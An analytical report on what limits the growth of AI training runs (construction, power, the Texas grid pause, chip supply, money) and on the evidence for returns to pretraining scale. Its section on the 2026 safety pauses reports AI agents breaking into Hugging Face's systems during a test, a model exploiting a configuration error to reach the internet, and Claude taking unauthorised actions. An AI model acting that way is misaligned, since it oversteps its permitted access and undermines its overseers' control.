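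The Information takes the opposite view and calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of up to 156 GW of data center demand by 2030, which it says could require almost $7 trillion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies are much smaller than the hyperscalers and could well run short of capital before OpenAI or Anthropic does.

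### Construction time and electricity

More money can do little to enlarge the sites available for 2027, because a gigawatt site typically takes 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimates for individual sites ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing or construction until facility power reaches 1 GW, so the figure excludes the time needed to find land and negotiate a power supply. By this measure, New Carlisle took about 25 months, Abilene 29, and Colossus 2 less than 16.

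A 100-day run for a model released in December 2027 would have to start in late May 2027. At the typical pace, a new gigawatt site would have had to break ground by about April 2025 to be ready by then. A site that breaks ground in December 2026 would reach a gigawatt in early 2029, or in spring 2028 if it were built as fast as Colossus 2.

On-site gas turbines shortened the wait for electricity at Colossus 2, but delays to gas plants held up Prometheus. Turbines also need air-quality permits, so builders who avoid the grid still depend on regulators.

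### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit the data centers seeking to join the Texas grid and to approve no new connections until the audit was finished. ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to each large project. Large users had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The same report attributes about 90% of the requests to data centers.

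Much of that demand will never materialise. The chairman of the Public Utility Commission, the state's electricity regulator, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). Joining the queue was cheap, because most projects had to put up only $50,000 per megawatt as security to enter the study (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). For a gigawatt, that is $50 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of building the site.

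In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data center projects. The freeze lasted eight weeks. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, and one of the first permits apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase.

Grid approvals still appear to be on hold in early December. ERCOT has responses from 95% of the projects and plans to finish its audit by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). It will present the findings to the Public Utility Commission on 17 December. Even if approvals restart then, they may soon stop again. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centers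 until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The grid order may not apply to sites that generate all their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Microsoft's expansion at Abilene and Google's Goodnight site involve gas plants of 900 MW or more, so they may depend less on ERCOT than on environmental permits. A broad moratorium could still delay them. Goodnight matters most for 2027 because it is one of the few sites due that year that could overtake Colossus 2. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County is not due until late 2028, which leaves more time to resolve any dispute.

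### How long developers can outgrow the chip supply

The world will have enough chips for a run on the 4x line in 2027. To train a model for release that December, the run would need about 2.8 million H100e for 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Roughly 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and if that number tripled in 2026, the run would need about 6% of the new total.

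Chip supply becomes a problem later, because the leading developers are growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the operating stock at the end of that year. Smaller developers, other kinds of AI and systems that choose social media posts and ads used much of the rest. The leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share while others hold most of the chips, but eventually they run out of chips to take over.

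Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. They would use everything after 5.6 years.

That may be optimistic, because the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If this continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

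The next table repeats the calculation with slower growth and with all five leading developers, which had about 38% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. It shows how long developers whose compute grows 4x a year would take to use all the world's AI compute.

| Developers and starting share | World stock grows 3x a year | World stock grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
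| Five leading developers, 38% | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |

The limit would take effect well before any share reached 100%, because other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and Google and Meta need chips for their older businesses. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% that year, a sign of tight supply.

Slower growth at the leading developers would postpone the limit. OpenAI has internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow about 2.5x a year, down from 3x before.

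A large increase in chip production would also postpone it, but the cost would soon become enormous. Capex is growing 1.7x a year and performance per dollar 1.49x, which together imply 2.5x annual growth in chip sales, about what is observed. To raise that rate to 4x with the same improvement in chips, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Better chips could also raise the rate to 4x, but if spending kept growing 1.7x a year, performance per dollar would have to improve 2.4x a year.

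A developer whose total compute grew only 2.5x a year could still grow its largest run 4x a year for almost three years by raising that run's share of the compute from 10% to 40%.

### The safety pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune (2026), it had never before paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The largest run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold four days later.

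A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October under tighter security and without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

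Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) tasks for several weeks after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests. Most of its RL had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Neither company appears to have said that it stopped pretraining. OpenAI's August announcement describes pauses in RL and in research that let models run code or use tools. Press reports on the September pause refer to training in general, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that RL and internal use of the models resumed. Treating pretraining differently makes technical sense because the model runs code and uses tools only in RL, and these abilities can give it a way out of its test environment.

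The pauses had little effect on the scale of training. If training compute grows 4x a year, a two-week delay reduces a run's compute by about 5%, while the four-month delay at Colossus 2 reduces it by a factor of 1.6. OpenAI's new monitoring could have a larger effect over time. It adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for monitored inference, so a fixed number of chips can generate about a sixth less text for monitored RL.

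A longer slowdown would probably need cooperation between companies or governments, since a company that pauses alone falls behind. After the attack on Hugging Face, several leading safety experts signed a public letter urging countries to coordinate the pace of development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was important to "start building tools for coordinating this sort of pacing" across companies and countries. Anthropic renewed its call for pacing, but none of these statements set an agreed limit on training compute.

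### Which limits come first

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how closely the size of training runs already follows data-centre construction. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at Stargate, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the run took place at Abilene, 100,000 chips would have been almost all of those operating there before the third and fourth buildings opened in late May. Over 100 days at 30% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would perform 6.5×10^26 FLOP in BF16 or 1.3×10^27 in FP8, both more than Grok 4's estimated total. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted or how many of the chips worked on it at once.

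Construction and power are likely to remain the tightest physical limits in 2027. Almost every site that could contribute to a model released that year is already open or under construction, and nothing much larger than Colossus 2 is due before late 2027. Money mainly lets a developer rent existing chips, as Anthropic does from SpaceX.

Money and chip supply should tighten from 2028 on, once a run on the 4x line costs tens of billions of dollars and the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute. They could matter sooner if investors lost confidence, because that would stop work on sites planned for 2028 before it affected those opening in 2027. Safety decisions have no such timetable, and another serious incident could stop a run within days, even at a site with plenty of power and chips.

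## What bigger pretraining runs have shown so far

The returns to pretraining scale are the improvement a developer gets from using more compute for pretraining and changing nothing else. If these returns are poor, gigawatt sites are better used for RL or for serving customers. Several leading models since early 2025 probably had larger pretraining runs than their predecessors, but their developers also changed a great deal else and published few figures, so it is hard to tell how much the larger runs helped.

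### How prediction error falls with compute

If a developer divides compute well between parameters and training data, a model's loss follows a power law:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−0.154)

C is pretraining compute and k is a constant. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text completely. The rest is the reducible loss. The exponent and the constants used in the table come from the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law.

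| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 1.799 |
| 10^27 | 0.077 | 1.767 |
| 10^28 | 0.054 | 1.744 |

Ten times more compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times more compute. From 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the total loss falls by less than 2%. The larger model then gives the correct next token a probability about 3% higher on average, which makes the probability of a whole 100-token passage roughly 25 times higher. The exact values are uncertain because DeepMind fitted the law to runs below 10^24 FLOP.

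Task performance need not improve in proportion to the drop in loss, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular task. The size of the improvement also depends on the task's length. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to its score on a one-step test, but it raises the completion rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

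OpenAI's researchers describe the link between loss and intelligence as loose. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes parts of a talk by the team behind that model, in which one speaker says that developers can predict the loss, and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The team prefers to measure loss on OpenAI's private code, because a model trained on the whole internet may have memorised a public test.

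### What larger models gained within one family

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Meta's older Llama models allow a rough estimate of how much the score rises with training compute, because Meta published their sizes and token counts and trained the models within each family in much the same way. The scores below are from Epoch AI, and the other figures are calculated.

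| Family | Models | Increase in compute | Index | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B and 65B | 14x | 96.0 to 109.7 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 10x | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 405B | about 50x | 115.4 to 129.0 | 8 |

Ten times more compute therefore raised scores by about 8 to 15 points. This estimate is crude because the scores have margins of error of several points and Meta mostly enlarged the models without adding data in proportion, which is not the best use of compute. The last step, from Llama 3.1 70B to 405B, was the weakest, with six times more compute adding only 3.5 points. All of these runs used less than 5×10^25 FLOP, so they cannot show what happens at 10^27.

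The next table compares each of five newer models with an earlier one from the same developer. The last column shows how far the index would have risen in the same time at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

| Model | Developer's statement on scale | Compared with | Index gain | Gain at usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Next order of magnitude after GPT-4 | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 8.3 | 3.8 |
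| Gemini 3 Pro | No figures | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | No figures found | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | New base model | GPT-5.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Largest run yet, over 100,000 chips | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 | 2.1 |

Most of these scores have a margin of two or three points either way, so the smaller gains could be noise.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of pretraining scale, because OpenAI released it without the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model but gives no parameter count or FLOP figure. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025), Chen placed the model at the "next order of magnitude", counting efficiency improvements as well as compute. Estimates of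 its training compute range from 3 to about 20 times GPT-4's.

The results depended heavily on the comparison. OpenAI published these scores:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
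| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gains in competition mathematics and factual knowledge. But o3-mini, a small and cheap model, still did far better in mathematics. Altman had warned that GPT-4.5 would not "crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Programming was a bigger commercial problem. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster.

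The model's high price was a further drawback. By Lockwood's figures, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output as it did for a version of GPT-4o. The model's knowledge was also out of date at release, since it ended in October 2023, and The Decoder suggests that the model missed later advances in synthetic data.

Lockwood called GPT-4.5 a nail in the coffin for scaling laws and Axios wrote of diminishing returns, while Chen said OpenAI was seeing "the same returns" as before. Chen and Axios can both be right. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible loss, but it takes ten times as much additional compute as the previous increase and lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

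GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points above the original GPT-4 on the index. If it used about ten times more compute, that gain is within the range of the Llama families. But nearly two years of better methods should also have raised the score, so the gain from compute alone was probably smaller.

Within two months, two cheaper models, GPT-4.1 and an updated DeepSeek-V3, matched GPT-4.5's score. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or between a twentieth and a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute. DeepSeek had improved the updated version with techniques from its reasoning model, so its score was not the result of pretraining alone.

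### Gemini 3 and the Grok comparison

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's research leads, wrote on X that better pretraining had produced a jump from version 2.5 as large as any the team had seen. He also credited post-training. His statement shows that pretraining still had room to improve, but Google has not said whether the improvement came from more compute, better data or a better design.

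Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index, but progress stayed close to its usual pace. A month later Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper and presumably smaller model that scored only 1.3 points lower.

xAI's models give a reason not to credit compute alone. Despite the largest known training run, Grok 4 scored only 146.9, and GPT-5 reached 150 a month later with much less compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 did score almost 8 points above Grok 3, but with hardly more compute, so most of that gain probably came from RL and other changes.

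### Claude Mythos and its successors

Anthropic appears to have published no parameter count or compute figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Outsiders inferred that the model was large from its price of $25 per million input tokens, five times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Some took the model as proof that pretraining had never stopped improving models. They said Anthropic had built its Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 by adding RL to one base model, and that Mythos was the first built on a much larger one.

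However, Mythos 5, released in June, costs only $10, and nothing suggests that Anthropic shrank the model by more than half in two months. The first price probably also reflected a shortage of suitable hardware.

Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5, scored 162.5 in June, 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, which was released less than two weeks earlier. The forum analyst behind the yearly estimates for 2026–2031 guesses that Mythos 5's base model took up to four times as much pretraining compute as Opus. If that is right and Fable 5 has the same base model, extrapolating from the Llama families would give a gain of up to 5 to 9 points. Fable 5's gain is at the low end of that range, but both assumptions are guesses. In July, Claude Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5.

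From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the index rose 12 points in under nine months, faster than for the leading models as a whole. If Anthropic did this with a single base model, as guessed above, rapid progress did not require larger pretraining runs, which also counts in favour of RL. However, Anthropic may have changed the base model along the way, since it cut the price of Opus by two thirds at version 4.5.

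### GPT-5.5

OpenAI has been clearer that GPT-5.5 involved new pretraining. In April 2026, Brockman described its base model, Spud, as "a new pre-train" that drew on about two years of research (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He did not give the model's size, but OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, which suggests it is larger. The forum analyst thinks its training may have reached 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

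GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the index, about what seven weeks of progress normally bring. Because the index is an average of benchmarks, it could miss part of the benefit. Brockman expected users to notice better understanding of instructions and context, which people in the industry call "big model smell", but that is hard to measure.

He also argued that the gains from each stage of training multiply, because a better base model makes fewer mistakes when it practises tasks in RL and so learns faster. If so, GPT-4.5 was an unfair test of bigger pretraining runs, because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it.

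Brockman's claim that a leap in programming ability in December 2025 came largely from better base models fits the record less well. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the company's loss chart, clear improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips. Jensen Huang gives a similar number, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. PC Gamer takes him to mean server racks, but 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than any site has.

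It is less clear how OpenAI used the chips. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pretrain, Brockman said OpenAI was not discussing internal details, but added that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment. Axios reports that, for the first time at OpenAI, other models played a significant part in supervising the training. The largest run could therefore have been mainly pretraining, mainly RL, or a mixture.

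OpenAI reports that Astra, the product of its largest training run, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's index, Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra's lead comes from mathematics. In software engineering, it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

### What changed besides scale

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most important alternative to bigger pretraining runs as an explanation for higher scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 13 points above GPT-4o, its probable base, with at most about 30% more training compute. GPT-4.5 scored only 8 points above GPT-4o after a far larger pretraining run. DeepSeek documented that its reasoning model R1 was built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3.

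More computation at answer time also raises scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends longer on each question than GPT-5.5, scored 3 points higher, a larger gain than GPT-5.5 made over GPT-5.4. The software around a model can matter even more. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured that score with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. With ARC Prize's standard software, it measured 62.7%.

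Raw FLOP is a less reliable measure of scale for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, a total-to-active ratio of 18. Raising the total while keeping the active number fixed lets a model store more and adds almost nothing to training FLOP. Using a January 2025 paper on sparse models, the forum analyst estimates that a model with a ratio of 8 matches a dense model trained with three times the compute, and a model with a ratio of 30 matches one trained with six times. By that estimate, a developer that moved from 8 to 30 would get the benefit of doubling its compute without using more FLOP.

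Better training data would have a similar effect, and outsiders can see even less of it.

### What a steady 14 points a year can show

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the growth of RL.

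This rules out a general stall in 2025 and 2026, at least on the tasks benchmarks measure. It cannot show why the models improved, because the index records only results. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it probably took less training compute.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the index rose by 27 points while the pretraining loss on OpenAI's chart barely improved, apart from GPT-4.5. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen seven times faster than before, yet the index has risen at roughly the same pace. Benchmark scores may depend little on pretraining loss. Alternatively, the easy gains from RL may have begun to run out just as pretraining started improving again, so that gains from pretraining replaced them. The index combines both kinds of gains into a single score, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

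The Llama figures give a rough estimate of how much pretraining could contribute. Growth of 5x a year is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase, that would add about 6 to 11 points a year, or 40% to 75% of the observed rise. The contribution must have been smaller in 2025, when the best models were not growing that fast.

Epoch AI has a more formal statistical method, which uses the index and each model's training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. But it needs compute figures, which are missing for the closed models of 2026.

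### The supply of training data

More compute also needs more text. For a run of C FLOP with r training tokens per active parameter, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

D = √(C × r ÷ 6)

The best value of r depends on the model's design. The Chinchilla paper found about 20, and Meta found about 40 for Llama 3.1 405B. The forum analyst estimates 120 for a sparse model with a ratio of 8 and 240 for a ratio of 30. The table applies these values to a run of 10^28 FLOP.

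| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 40 | 6.5 trillion | 258 trillion |
| 120 | 3.7 trillion | 447 trillion |
| 240 | 2.6 trillion | 632 trillion |

The analyst assumes that a developer can collect about 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. A sparse model would then need two to three times more data than is available. For 2028, the analyst expects a run of 2×10^28 FLOP at a ratio of 30, which would need about 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times the assumed supply.

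Developers can repeat data, and the first few repetitions are almost as useful as fresh data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Under their formula, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh data. Sixteen passes are equivalent to only about 10.6 times as much, and 40 passes to about 15 times.

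The analyst splits the data shortage equally between repetition and model size, so the 2028 model would see each token 2.1 times and have 2.1 times as many active parameters as would otherwise be best. It would use 15 times as much compute as the 2026 model, and greater sparsity would double the benefit to 30 times. The analyst guesses that the data shortage would reduce this to about 20 times.

Replies to the analyst's post challenged these figures in both directions. One commenter cited a newer scaling law in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, which would make the shortage worse. The analyst replied that the experiments behind that law stop at 3×10^21 FLOP, and preferred to assume a stable ratio. The commenter also pointed out that a token of code lowers the loss less than a token of ordinary language. In the other direction, developers may have far more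 data than the analyst assumes, including images, video and code from their users, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

Lockwood quotes a member of the GPT-4.5 team who said that OpenAI had been limited mainly by compute up to GPT-4, but was "much more data bound" in some respects from GPT-4.5 on. The team expected a series of improvements of 10% or 20% in how much a model learns from each token.

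### The case for scale and the case for other methods

People who think scaling still works can point out that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as smaller models had led people to expect. It was poorly received because people compared it with models that also had reasoning training. In late 2025, Brockman told Fortune (2025) that there was "no bend in the scaling laws". According to Transformer, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said that pretraining was only on hold until reasoning caught up, meaning that developers would return to larger pretraining runs once RL, too, needed ever more compute for the same gain. OpenAI's largest run and its falling loss in 2026 are consistent with this. However, OpenAI has an interest in saying that scaling still works, since it is asking investors to pay for larger sites.

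The evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that other methods improved models more than bigger pretraining runs did. RL on existing base models brought larger gains than GPT-4.5's pretraining at a fraction of the cost, and the model trained with the most compute was not the best. Larger runs returned in 2026, but data, design and RL also improved and the overall pace of progress hardly changed, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much the larger runs contributed.

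The two views are compatible if the gains from each stage of training multiply. In that case, RL produced quick gains first because developers had neglected it, and further gains from it now depend on better base models. The public data do not provide a direct test of this.

### The comparison that would decide

A developer could test it by pretraining two models with the same recipe and different compute, for example 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Both would need the same data mixture, sparsity and number format, with parameters and tokens scaled together. The developer would then compare the models before and after giving both the same RL.

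If the larger model were 8 to 15 points ahead before RL, pretraining would still be improving models at the rate seen in the Llama families. A smaller gap after RL would mean that RL can partly replace scale, and a wider gap would support Brockman's claim that the gains from the stages multiply. The developer should also compare the models at equal cost per answer, because the smaller one could reason for longer for the same money. The comparison needs at least about a tenfold difference in compute, because a threefold difference would produce an expected gap of only 4 to 7 points, and the lower end of that range is close to the margin of error.

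The test would not cost much for a company that already plans a large run. At $2 per H100e-hour, with 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, pretraining would cost about $940 million for the larger model and $94 million for the smaller. The test would also be easier at 10^27 FLOP, where a sparse model with a ratio of 8 would need about 140 trillion tokens, which is within the analyst's estimate of the supply. At 10^28 FLOP, repeated data would complicate the comparison.

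OpenAI probably has much of the evidence already. Chen said the company predicts each model's performance from all its earlier models, and the GPT-4.5 team mentioned several very large trial runs. If OpenAI added training compute to its published chart of pretraining loss, outsiders could at least check whether the loss still follows the power law.
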